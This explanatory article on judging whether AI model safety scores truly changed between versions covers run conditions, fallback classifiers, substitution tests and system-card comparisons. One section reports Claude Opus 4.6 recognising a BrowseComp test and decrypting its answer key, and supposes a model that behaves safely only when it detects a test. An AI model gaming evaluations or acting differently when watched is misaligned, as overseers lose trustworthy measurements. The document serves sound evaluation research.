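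More resources reduce infrastructure errors and let the agent use more demanding methods. Under the strict limit, the system shut down any attempt that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed (p = 0.40) because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use methods that had been impossible before. For example, some models begin one statistics task by installing a large collection of standard software. If there is too little memory for this, the attempt ends before the model has written any of its solution.

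Anthropic discovered the effect because its scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard. Both systems used the recommended allowances, but the leaderboard's let an attempt exceed them briefly and Anthropic's didn't. A record that both runs "followed the recommended specification" would not have shown this difference.

The six-point gap is between the two extremes, and few evaluators would go from one to the other by accident. Between the strict limit and three times the allowance, scores differed by just under 2 points. The effect also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no p-value for this rise. If the chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, so the rise could be noise, although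 the score rose with each increase in memory.

Anthropic has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly under heavy use, but it hasn't measured this. If the effect is real, a run on a quiet Sunday before an update and one on a busy Monday after it would differ for reasons that don't appear in either run's settings. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any gap below 3 percentage points between models on such tests until their setups are known to match. The same caution seems sensible when comparing two runs of one model.

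### Requests that another model answers

Some replies in an evaluation run may not come from the model being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it placed *classifiers*, programs that look for dangerous requests, in front of the model. They screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. Flagged requests never reached Fable 5. Depending on how the user had connected, either an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request or the user received a refusal.

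*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent tests were affected when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Another tester, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second best of any model, when Opus 4.8's answers counted, and 55.56%, which ranked 94th, when every refusal counted as a failure. If both figures come from the same replies, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, where few tasks involve the screened subjects, the two methods differed by only 0.2 points.

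An evaluator could easily overlook the switch. In Claude Code, the answer didn't show which model had written it, so evaluators had to search a separate log. On its leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis added "Opus 4.8 Fallback" to Fable 5's name. On a later version of the leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, newer Claude models are labeled "Default Fallback", which doesn't identify the fallback model.

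Changes to a safety classifier can shift the measured rate, especially in safety evaluations, because their prompts are the kind that classifiers are built to block. Vals AI reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions drew refusals. A test made up of such questions mostly measures the classifier. If a classifier stops 360 of 400 harmful prompts, and the model gives unsafe replies to 30% of the 40 that get through, the evaluator counts 12 unsafe replies. If the developer later loosens the classifier so that it stops only 327, then 73 prompts get through and the expected count rises to about 22. Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so the count can shift in this way without a new version of the model.

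Whether this counts as a change again depends on the evaluator's claim. Users of the service would receive more unsafe replies, but retraining the model would not fix the cause, which lies elsewhere in the service.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may respond differently to a prompt when it recognizes that the prompt is part of a test. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, describes a case from BrowseComp. Opus 4.6 detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key to get the answers.

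The revised report on Opus 4.6 gives some idea of how much such behaviour can affect a score. In a multi-agent setup, Anthropic found 11 BrowseComp problems with unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the agents still solved 8, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The effect was small, at least for the cases the check caught. The count doesn't measure how often the model recognised the test, because it covers unintended solutions of any kind and because a model could recognise a test and still answer as it normally would.

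On a safety test, recognition would be more likely to hide errors. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 6% of a certain kind of request in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 8% of the prompts in a 400-prompt evaluation as tests, it should produce about 22 unsafe replies. If an update raises that share to half, the same prompts should produce 12. The drop looks like a large improvement in safety, but ordinary users still receive unsafe replies to 6% of these requests.

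This shift comes from the update itself, not from a change such as a new grader or a lower memory limit. It would appear even if an evaluator kept the prompts, grader, settings and machines the same. The model's behaviour has changed on the 400 test prompts, but it would be false to extend that claim to prompts that users write themselves.

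## How can a fair comparison be set up while the old model can still be run?

Developers often keep an old version available for some time after an update, and anyone with a copy of an open model can keep it indefinitely. While both versions are available, the evaluator can test them side by side instead of comparing the new version with results from months ago.

In the strongest design, both versions answer the same prompts during the same hours, and a coin toss decides which version answers each prompt first. The evaluator then shuffles all the replies together and gives them to one grader, who doesn't know which version wrote which reply.

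| Element | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same hours | New dates in system prompts, product changes or busy servers that affect only one run | The two versions may run on different machines |
| Same prompts | A harder or easier set in one run | The set may not resemble real use |
| Random order | Anything that drifts during the test, such as a service slowing down | One version may get the worse moments by chance |
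| One grader | Stricter marking in one run | The grader may misjudge one version's style |
| Grader unaware of the version | Expectations about the update | A reply's style may reveal the version |

Random order also makes the p-value more trustworthy. McNemar's test assumes that if nothing has changed, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, and choosing the order by coin toss makes that true. For example, if the versions are identical and a server fault spoils one of the two replies to a prompt, the error is equally likely to be counted against either version.

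A developer can reserve machines for its evaluations, but Anthropic points out that outsiders usually can't. It suggests running public coding evaluations at several times of day and on several days to average out the noise.

### Separating the model from the setup

Suppose the running example's setup also changed between the two runs, perhaps through a new grader and a new system prompt. The evaluator can run the old model in the new setup to separate the two causes. If it gives 20 unsafe replies in 400, or 5.0%, the rise from 3.0% to 5.5% splits into two steps:

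| Step | Unsafe replies | Rise | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old setup to new setup | 12 to 20 | 2.0 points | −0.7 to +4.7 | 0.15 |
| New setup, old model to new model | 20 to 22 | 0.5 points | −2.6 to +3.6 | 0.75 |
| Both changes together | 12 to 22 | 2.5 points | −0.3 to +5.3 | 0.08 |

The setup seems to account for 80% of the rise, but 400 trials per run are far too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the difference between the two effects (setup minus model) is −3.6 to +6.6 points, so the model could easily have had the larger effect. Chance variation in the middle run is a particular problem because both estimates depend on that run. If two of its 20 unsafe replies were due to chance, removing them would lower the setup's estimated effect from 2.0 to 1.5 points and raise the model's from 0.5 to 1.0.

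With 4,000 trials per run and the same rates, the intervals would narrow to 1.1 to 2.9 points for the setup and −0.5 to +1.5 for the model. Using the same prompts in every run can also narrow the intervals, as pairing did earlier. With 400 prompts, if 2 failed only in the old setup and 10 only in the new one, the setup's effect would have an interval of 0.3 to 3.7 points and an exact McNemar p-value of 0.039.

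If possible, the old model should also be rerun in the old setup. A stored result may be months old, and the first step would then include the effects of everything else that has changed since.

To check whether the setup affects both models equally, the evaluator needs a fourth run, with the new model in the old setup. If 3.5% of the replies in that run are unsafe, the update adds 0.5 percentage points in either setup, and the rise can be clearly divided between the model and the setup. If 5.5% are unsafe, the update adds 2.5 points in the old setup but only 0.5 in the new one, so the share of the rise due to the model depends on which setup the evaluator uses to measure it. With 400 trials per run, the 95% interval for the difference between the update's effects in the two setups extends about 4.2 points either side of the estimate, so only a very large difference would be clear.

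### Partial remedies

If the evaluator has kept the old model's replies, a change of grader is the easiest cause to remove, because the new grader can be run on those replies. Suppose it marks 20 of the 400 stored replies as unsafe, where the old grader marked 12. The replies haven't changed, so the extra 8 must come from the grading. The fair comparison is then between 20 for the old model and 22 for the new one.

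The grader should score both sets of replies in one shuffled batch, because an AI grader may have changed since the second run. Regrading only the replies marked unsafe would bias the result, just as retesting only the failures does. Regrading everything by hand takes a lot of work, but a sample can give an unreliable estimate when errors are rare. If a person checks all 22 flagged replies and 100 of the 378 others, each unsafe reply found among those 100 counts as 3.78 unsafe replies and raises the estimated rate by almost one percentage point.

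If the prompts have changed, the evaluator can limit the comparison to the prompts that both runs used, as Calcraft did with BridgeBench. If half the prompts are shared, the standard error grows by about 41%. The shared prompts may also be unusual, for example because someone replaced the ones that the old model always passed. Limiting the comparison this way doesn't correct for different settings or machines.

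### How many repeat runs?

Two or three repeat runs of the old model give a very poor estimate of how much its score varies from run to run. The table assumes that scores from repeat runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Repeat runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Gap needed for a new run to differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 to 48 points | 23.3 points |
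| 3 | 0.8 to 9.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 5 | 0.9 to 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.0 to 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 30 | 1.2 to 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

The last column compares one run of the new model with the average of k repeat runs:

gap needed = t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the observed standard deviation, and t replaces the usual 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty in s. The value of t is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten.

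Three runs are often too few to detect between-run variation. If the underlying error rate is 3% and each run uses 400 fresh prompts, sampling noise alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 points, between-run variation has roughly tripled the variance. A chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect this about 38% of the time with three runs and 79% with ten.

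Spreading a fixed number of trials over many short runs is therefore better. In this example, one run of 4,000 trials estimates the rate with a standard error of 1.3 points, because it samples only one day's conditions. Ten runs of 400 trials on different days have a standard error of about 0.5 points.

Ortin ran the 164 HumanEval problems at least 30 times with each of two models, then continued until the 95% interval for the average score was at most one point wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder needed 67, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Both standard deviations are below what the textbook formula gives for sampling noise, so there is no sign of additional variation between runs. But he lists a single date and time for the whole experiment, so it provides little evidence about how scores change from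 week to week.

### What to record

A later comparison is only possible if someone has kept the right information. Ortin's reporting standard includes the model's exact identifier, the settings, the prompts, the time, the software versions and the rule for stopping, but not the replies, which an evaluator needs for regrading. Zahran and colleagues also recommend fixing and logging the date in the system prompt. Anthropic recommends giving two figures for an agent's memory, the guaranteed amount and the limit at which the system stops the attempt.

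| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Full text sent to the model, including the system prompt and its date | Templates and products can add text that the evaluator never sees |
| Every reply, with its prompt and grade | Allows regrading, paired tests and comparisons on shared prompts |
| Exact model version, and which model wrote each reply | A service may pass some requests to another model |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and seed | Defaults can change without notice |
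| The grader's version and instructions | A stricter grader looks like a worse model |
| Time of each request | Links odd results to known faults or busy periods |
| Software versions, chips, tools and both memory figures | Each can change an agent's results |
| Errors, retries and excluded trials | A server error can look like a refusal |
| Planned number of trials and stopping rule | The p-value depends on them |

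Even a complete record can't restore an online service that has changed. Ortin's entry for Gemini describes the service "as available on that date", with no seed, and nobody can recreate those conditions later.

### Is the old model still the old model?

Rerunning the old model helps only if the service still supplies it. A service may change the model without changing its name, and a reseller may substitute a cheaper model without disclosing it. Researchers have developed ways to test for such substitutions by comparing replies.

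Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a test of two samples. The null hypothesis is that a service's replies and a set of trusted replies come from the same distribution. Their test measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the text matches, then calculates:

distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

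If the samples come from different models, replies resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample, and the distance between the samples is large. Shuffling the replies between the samples many times shows how large that distance gets by chance.

With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It was much weaker at distinguishing a model run with 16-bit numbers from the same model run with 32-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the originals. But a difference in replies does not necessarily mean a difference in errors. On a coding test, the amount by which two services' replies differed explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

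Later methods cost much less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and compare the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On small changes to five open models, their method reached an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. However, only 23% of the services they tried reveal these probabilities. Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services, but no provider confirmed any of them.

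*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts to which a model at temperature zero gives different first words on different tries, because two words are almost tied for most likely. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year.

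Its simplest rule flags a change when a word appears in one sample but not the other, which can cause many false alarms in small samples. If a model is equally likely to begin a reply with either of two words, three new replies will all begin with the same word 25% of the time. With ten replies, this falls to 0.2%. The researchers therefore averaged several prompts where they could when they monitored 53 services for 23 days, and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight such shifts, and a provider's public list of changes directly confirmed one of them.

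Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. They ask for simple choices, such as a random number, because different models tend to give different answers. They send each of five such prompts to a service 50 times, run a chi-squared test on each prompt and combine the five p-values. For the four models in their cost analysis, over 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each check cost at most five cents. But the accuracy figure averages results for 15 substitutes and one service running the claimed model, so a test that caught every substitute would still score 99.5% if it wrongly flagged the genuine service 8% of the time.

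A service may also use a substitute model for only some replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) counts replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write, which requires a copy of that model. The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When 10% of 200 replies came from a substitute, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the detection rates were 42%, 33% and zero. This is discouraging for anyone checking updates, because they need to tell successive versions apart.

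These tests can also react to a change of settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that flagged a different model 78% of the time and the same model at a slightly different temperature 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model at a different reasoning effort 61% of the time, so a changed default like the one in Claude Code could look like a model substitution. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that text alone can't prove which component changed, and that a service may vary from one period to another.

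Passing the test is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't guarantee that a service provides the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

An evaluator who wants to use such a test later has to collect the trusted replies while the old model is certainly still available. One reply per prompt isn't enough for Model Equality Testing, which needs several replies to the same prompt to measure how much they vary when the model hasn't changed.

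## What can be concluded when the conditions of a run are not known?

Testing both versions side by side requires the old model, and regrading requires its saved replies. But companies retire old versions, and outsiders often have only two published percentages. Suppose in the running example the old model is gone, nobody saved its replies, and nobody knows whether the prompts, grader or settings changed between the run with 12 unsafe replies and the run with 22.

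The gap between the runs then has three parts:

observed change = effect of the update + effect of changed conditions + sampling noise

More prompts reduce the sampling noise, but they can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of the conditions. The rise of 2.5 points could come from an update that added 2.5 points under identical conditions, from a harmless update and a stricter grader, or from an update that added 5 points and a more lenient grader that subtracted 2.5. Even with a million prompts in each run, the evaluator would know the sum of the two effects almost exactly but not how much each contributed. No statistical test can tell these explanations apart, because they all predict the same data, so the evaluator needs information from outside the two runs.

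### How often would an unchanged model seem to change?

Let τ be the between-run standard deviation, the typical amount by which a run's conditions move its underlying rate. If the conditions of the two runs vary independently, the variance of the difference is:

Var(difference) = p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n + 2τ²

The z-test uses only the sampling variance, which is the part divided by n, and leaves out the between-run part, 2τ².

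If an unchanged model has an underlying error rate of 5%, τ is 1 percentage point, and each run has 400 trials, the z-test uses a standard deviation of 1.54 points for the difference, so a gap of 3.0 points counts as significant. The real standard deviation is √(1.54² + 2 × 1²) = 2.09 points. A gap of 3.0 points is therefore only 1.44 standard deviations, and the test raises a false alarm about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

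| Trials per run | False alarms from the z-test | Gap the z-test requires | Gap required after allowing for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 27% | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 4,000 | 52% | 1.0 point | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 68% | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |

Larger runs raise the false-alarm rate, because smaller gaps become significant in the z-test while the conditions shift the score as much as before. Pairing also raises the rate. If using the same 400 prompts in both runs cut the sampling standard error by a third, false alarms would rise from 15% to 25%.

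An evaluator who knew τ could use the full variance and bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%. But two runs aren't enough to estimate τ, because each run gives only one score. A large gap between the scores could be explained equally well by a real change with a small τ or by no change with a large τ.

### How large would a hidden shift have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* lets an evaluator test a conclusion without guessing what happened. The evaluator calculates how large an unrecorded shift would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then considers whether a shift that large is plausible.

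Suppose the runs had 4,000 independent trials each, with the same rates of 3.0% and 5.5%. The standard error is 0.45 points, the 95% interval for the rise is 1.6 to 3.4 points, and the p-value is about 0.00000003. If changed conditions added 1.6 points to the second run, the rest of the rise would no longer be significant. If they added 2.5 points, they would explain the whole rise, and if they added more than 3.4 points, the update would have made the model significantly safer.

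A grader that wrongly flagged an extra 1.7% of safe replies would produce a shift of 1.6 points. So would replacing 320 of the 4,000 prompts with ones 20 points more likely to draw an unsafe reply. If nobody kept a record of the grader and prompts, neither explanation seems far-fetched, so a p-value of 0.00000003 is much weaker evidence against the update than it looks.

The best way to estimate how much unknown conditions could shift the error rate is to use repeat runs of a similar model on the same prompts, spread over several weeks. If there are none, developers sometimes report the effect of a known change, which can be used instead. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had made the grader of a multilingual test stricter, and that an older model would score around 3% lower under the new grader. It printed the older model's scores without adjusting them. Experiments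 on memory limits and other settings also provide figures, but a shift measured on one test may not carry over to another. For example, a change that moves the score by 3 points on a test where half the answers are wrong may have little effect on a test where only 3% are wrong.

A Bayesian analysis turns such judgements into a probability. In the table, the prior for the update's effect is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each run's conditions shift its error rate by a random amount with standard deviation τ.

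| τ | p-value allowing for τ | Probability that the update raised the rate | Estimated effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000003 | over 99.9% | 2.4 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.003 | 99.7% | 2.1 points |
| 1 point | 0.09 | 91% | 1.6 points |
| 2 points | 0.38 | 69% | 0.8 points |

Every row uses the same data, so the probabilities differ only because of the assumption about τ. With τ at 1 point, unlimited trials would raise the probability from 91% to only 93%. The prior can also include the expected direction of a difference in conditions. If an evaluator has heard that the second grader was stricter, and expects this to have added about 1 point to the error rate, the evaluator should lower the probability from 91% to 79%.

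Anyone who publishes only one row can choose a small τ to blame the update or a large τ to excuse it, so publishing the whole table is fairer.

### What medicine learned from historical controls

Medical researchers face this problem when they compare patients on a new treatment with patients from an earlier trial, known as *historical controls*. Hospitals, diagnoses and general care may all have changed in the meantime. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock listed six conditions that historical controls should meet before researchers use them. They translate fairly directly to evaluations of AI models:

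| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for two runs |
|---|---|
| The earlier patients received a precisely defined standard treatment | The old score belongs to an exact version of the model, with known settings |
| They came from a recent trial with the same entry requirements | The old run is recent and chose its prompts by the same rules |
| Both trials assessed the treatment in the same way | Both runs used the same grader and criteria |
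| Important patient characteristics were similar | The mix of topics and difficulty was similar |
| The same organisation ran both trials, with largely the same investigators | The same team ran both evaluations, on the same systems |
| Nothing else suggests that the results should differ | There was no server fault, and nobody chose the prompts because the old model failed them |

Meeting all six makes a comparison more credible but can't rule out a change that nobody noticed. Pocock therefore also proposed treating the gap between old and new controls as a random bias with an average of zero, which gives the old data less weight. The same calculation shows how little an old run may be worth:

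equivalent fresh trials = p(1 − p)/(p(1 − p)/n + 2τ²)

With an error rate of 3% and τ at 1 point, an old run of 4,000 trials gives about as much information as 140 trials of the old model under today's conditions. An old run of 400 trials is equivalent to about 107, so the 3,600 extra trials in the larger run add the equivalent of just over 30.

Statisticians have since developed other ways to discount old data. A *power prior* weights the old results by a number between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.5, 4,000 old trials with 120 errors count as 2,000 with 60. The main objection is that the weight is hard to justify, because one old run can't show how much conditions have changed since. Researchers who choose the weight after seeing the results can also pick one that gives the conclusion they want.

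Some methods set the weight automatically by checking whether the old controls agree with new ones. This requires running the old model again, and a small run may not reveal a disagreement. If changed conditions had raised the old model's error rate from 3% to 5%, a new run of 200 trials would differ significantly from the old 4,000 only about a quarter of the time.

Discounting also helps evaluators less than it helps doctors. In a trial with both new and historical controls, giving the historical controls a low weight reduces the bias because the estimate then depends mostly on the new patients. When the old model is no longer available, its old score is the only control. Giving that score less weight widens the interval but doesn't change the estimate, so a grader that added 2 points still biases the result by 2 points. Discounting is still worthwhile because the narrower interval would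 overstate the precision of the result, but it can't correct a known bias.

### OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-5 Instant

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the version of 15 August. (A *system card* is the report on safety and capabilities that a company publishes with a model.)

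For 13 categories of harm, OpenAI gives each version's safety rate, the share of replies that AI graders didn't mark as unsafe. It doesn't give the number of conversations in any category, the graders' versions or accuracy, or any interval or p-value. It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Two of the tests, for mental health and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, didn't exist in August, so OpenAI ran them on the August version later. For the other 11, it doesn't say whether it ran that version again or reused stored scores.

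The comparison has clear strengths under Pocock's conditions, since one company tested two dated versions less than two months apart. Both versions appear in the same tables, so they probably faced the same prompts and graders. The main weakness is the choice of conversations, which favours the newer version just as retesting only the old model's failures would.

Readers can still use the rates alone to check whether the scores moved mostly in one direction. The score rose in 12 of the 13 categories and fell only for extremism. If nothing had changed and each category were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The pattern therefore suggests that something changed, but it doesn't show that the update was the cause, because a more lenient grader could also raise most of the scores.

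They can also work out how many trials per version would make each difference significant:

n = 1.96² × 2p(1 − p)/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p is the average of the two rates. Detecting the gain on self-harm intent would require about 190 independent conversations per version, but detecting the loss on extremism would require 7,900.

SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short factual questions, is the only test with a stated size. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. If both rates cover all the questions, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.07 for the fall in accuracy and 0.007 for the rise in made-up answers. Because the rates are rounded, the rise in made-up answers could be anything from 2 to 4 points, so its p-value could be as high as 0.07.

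Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions. Willison found this card "somewhat frustrating" because it reports results on an internal benchmark. It does, however, give outsiders something close to a repeat run:

| Category | August version, October card | October version, October card | Gain in October card | Trials per version for significance | Gain in November card |
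|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 65.3 points | about 10 | 69.3 points |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 46.9 points | about 10 | 29.8 points |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 8.5 points | 140 | 8.5 points |
| Non-violent illicit | 72.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 points | 220 | 10.7 points |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 5.9 points | 190 | 0.0 points |
| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% | 3.2 points | 720 | 3.4 points |
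| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | −0.8 points | 7,900 | 5.6 points |

The gain on self-harm intent disappeared, and the small loss on extremism became a gain. On personal data, both versions scored about 9 points higher in November. A shared shift suggests that the prompts or grading changed, and it cancels out when a reader compares the two versions within one card.

Nine categories kept the same name in both cards, which gives 18 scores to compare with their earlier values. The scores moved by a median of 2.5 points. Sampling noise could explain a change of that size, since two runs of 100 independent conversations at a safety rate of 90% would typically differ by nearly 3 points. Noise is a less likely explanation for the 18.1-point rise in the August version's score on emotional reliance. OpenAI had warned in October that its new evaluations might change.

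Mixing scores from different cards can reverse a result. In October, OpenAI reported four jailbreak scores for each version, averaging 94.7% safe for the August version and 96.9% for the October version. In November, it reported a single jailbreak score of 68.3% for the August version and 85.0% for the October version. Both cards show an improvement, but comparing the August version's average from the first card with the October version's score from the second would suggest that jailbreak resistance had fallen by almost 10 percentage points.

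The October version almost certainly does better on the conversations in the mental-health test, because the improvement is too large for this kind of problem to explain. Even if each version had only 100 independent conversations, a hidden shift would have to exceed 55 points to make the improvement statistically insignificant, and 55 points is three times the largest movement between the cards.

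It is much less clear how much better the updated model does in ordinary use. OpenAI describes the tests as close to a worst case, usually very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. In October, OpenAI also claimed that the update had cut undesired responses by 65–80%, but the tables don't show where this figure comes from. They imply that unsafe replies fell by 90% for mental health, 95% for emotional reliance and less than 50% for the two self-harm categories.

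### Do newer system cards make comparison easier?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models it released in August 2026, warns that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning. In a review of an OpenAI system card, also titled *GPT-5.6*, thezvi complains that many of the measurements are incompatible with past cards for this reason.

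A statistically significant improvement can mostly disappear when a later system card reports a new score for the older model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported a statistically significant improvement on non-violent illicit requests, from 92.3% safe for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 100% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 99.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same category, which shrinks the improvement from 7.7 points to 0.7. The score of GPT-5.1 Thinking, an even older model, rose from 83.7% to 99.0%. OpenAI explains that it uses the latest versions of older models and that evaluations vary somewhat. Readers can't tell whether the scores changed because of the models, the prompts or the grading.

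In contrast, GPT-5.4's own scores are identical in both cards in all nine categories. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce every figure, so OpenAI probably reused the March scores. If so, it compared GPT-5.5 with a historical control just after something had moved other models' scores by up to 15 points.

Developers also drop or replace tests. OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test before releasing GPT-5.4 because it wanted a harder one. For Astra, it dropped two tests of *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Replacing a test that every model passes is sensible, but results from before and after the change can be compared only if the developer also runs the old model on the new test. OpenAI ran two earlier models on its new jailbreak test.

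### What do companies mean by "no significant difference"?

OpenAI describes many declines as statistically weak without giving an interval or p-value. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes three non-significant regressions to "natural noise in the evaluation", but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real decline. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes two regressions as having "low statistical significance", so readers can't tell whether the p-value was 0.06 or 0.6.

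For the August 2026 models, OpenAI defines "comparably" as no statistically significant difference, which is clearer. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials, which OpenAI doesn't state but the scores may suggest. On extremism, six models each scored 94.3%, 92.5% or 90.6%. If each score is a simple share of the same set of conversations, the smallest set that fits has 53, with 3, 4 or 5 failures. Larger sets could also fit, but they would be less likely to produce so few different scores.

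In 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5 times and the model it replaced failed 3 times. Even 10 failures against 3 would not have been a significant difference under Fisher's test (p = 0.07), so a model could fail more than three times as often and still count as comparable. McNemar's test could detect a somewhat smaller change, but it would need at least six new failures, even if none of the old ones were fixed.

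A statistically significant decline can also have an innocent explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and traced the decline to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Reading the replies was the right response, but to make the comparison fair, OpenAI would also have to remove the translation requests from the older model's score, and it doesn't report doing so. Checking only disappointing results tends to make new models look better.

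Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a new test with 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas and gives a margin of error for each score. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly 99.18% of the time, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did so 99.28% of the time. Anthropic reports that the difference is statistically significant because the samples are so large, but that reading the responses showed no meaningful difference in safety.

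The difference may not even be statistically significant. If each prompt ran once in each of the two modes tested, the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.002. But Anthropic created several versions of each prompt in different styles, so the prompts aren't independent. A design effect above 2.4 would remove the significance, unless pairing offset this. A hidden shift of 0.035 percentage points, or about one reply in 2,800, would also remove it.

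For long conversations, Anthropic ran 98 test cases ten times each and found no significant difference between the two models in any of ten risk areas. Each area had about 98 conversations. If these were independent and 5% of the old model's conversations went badly, an unpaired test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the new model's rate were at least about 17%. Ten runs of the same test case aren't independent, so the smallest rise the test could reliably detect could be even larger.

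Confidence intervals also don't account for every source of error. OpenAI explained that its 95% intervals for ChatGPT agent on dangerous-capability tests reflect the randomness of repeated attempts at the same problems, and that they may be too narrow because they don't fully reflect the choice of problems. For Astra, OpenAI gives 95% intervals on a jailbreak test whose prompts came from programs instructed to defeat its past models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes low scores expected for the older models, and the intervals don't account for this bias.

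### Two better controls

OpenAI has published at least one useful control. To estimate how often unsafe replies occur in ordinary use, it takes real conversations with the old model and has the new model rewrite the last reply. In March 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's rewritten replies with GPT-5.2's original ones. GPT-5.4 had a lower rate of unsafe replies in 8 of 11 categories, but rewriting replies outside the live product could itself have changed the rate.

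In April, OpenAI also had the old model, by then GPT-5.4, rewrite its own replies. The rates differed from those in the original conversations even though the model was the same, and OpenAI concluded that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. An evaluator can compare rewritten replies from both the new and old models, so that both sets have gone through the same process.

*A/B tests* handle changed conditions even better because they assign users at random to the old or new version during the same period. But unsafe replies are rare in ordinary use, so their estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI reported a possible decline on emotional reliance with "low statistical confidence" and warned that these tests have wide error bars.

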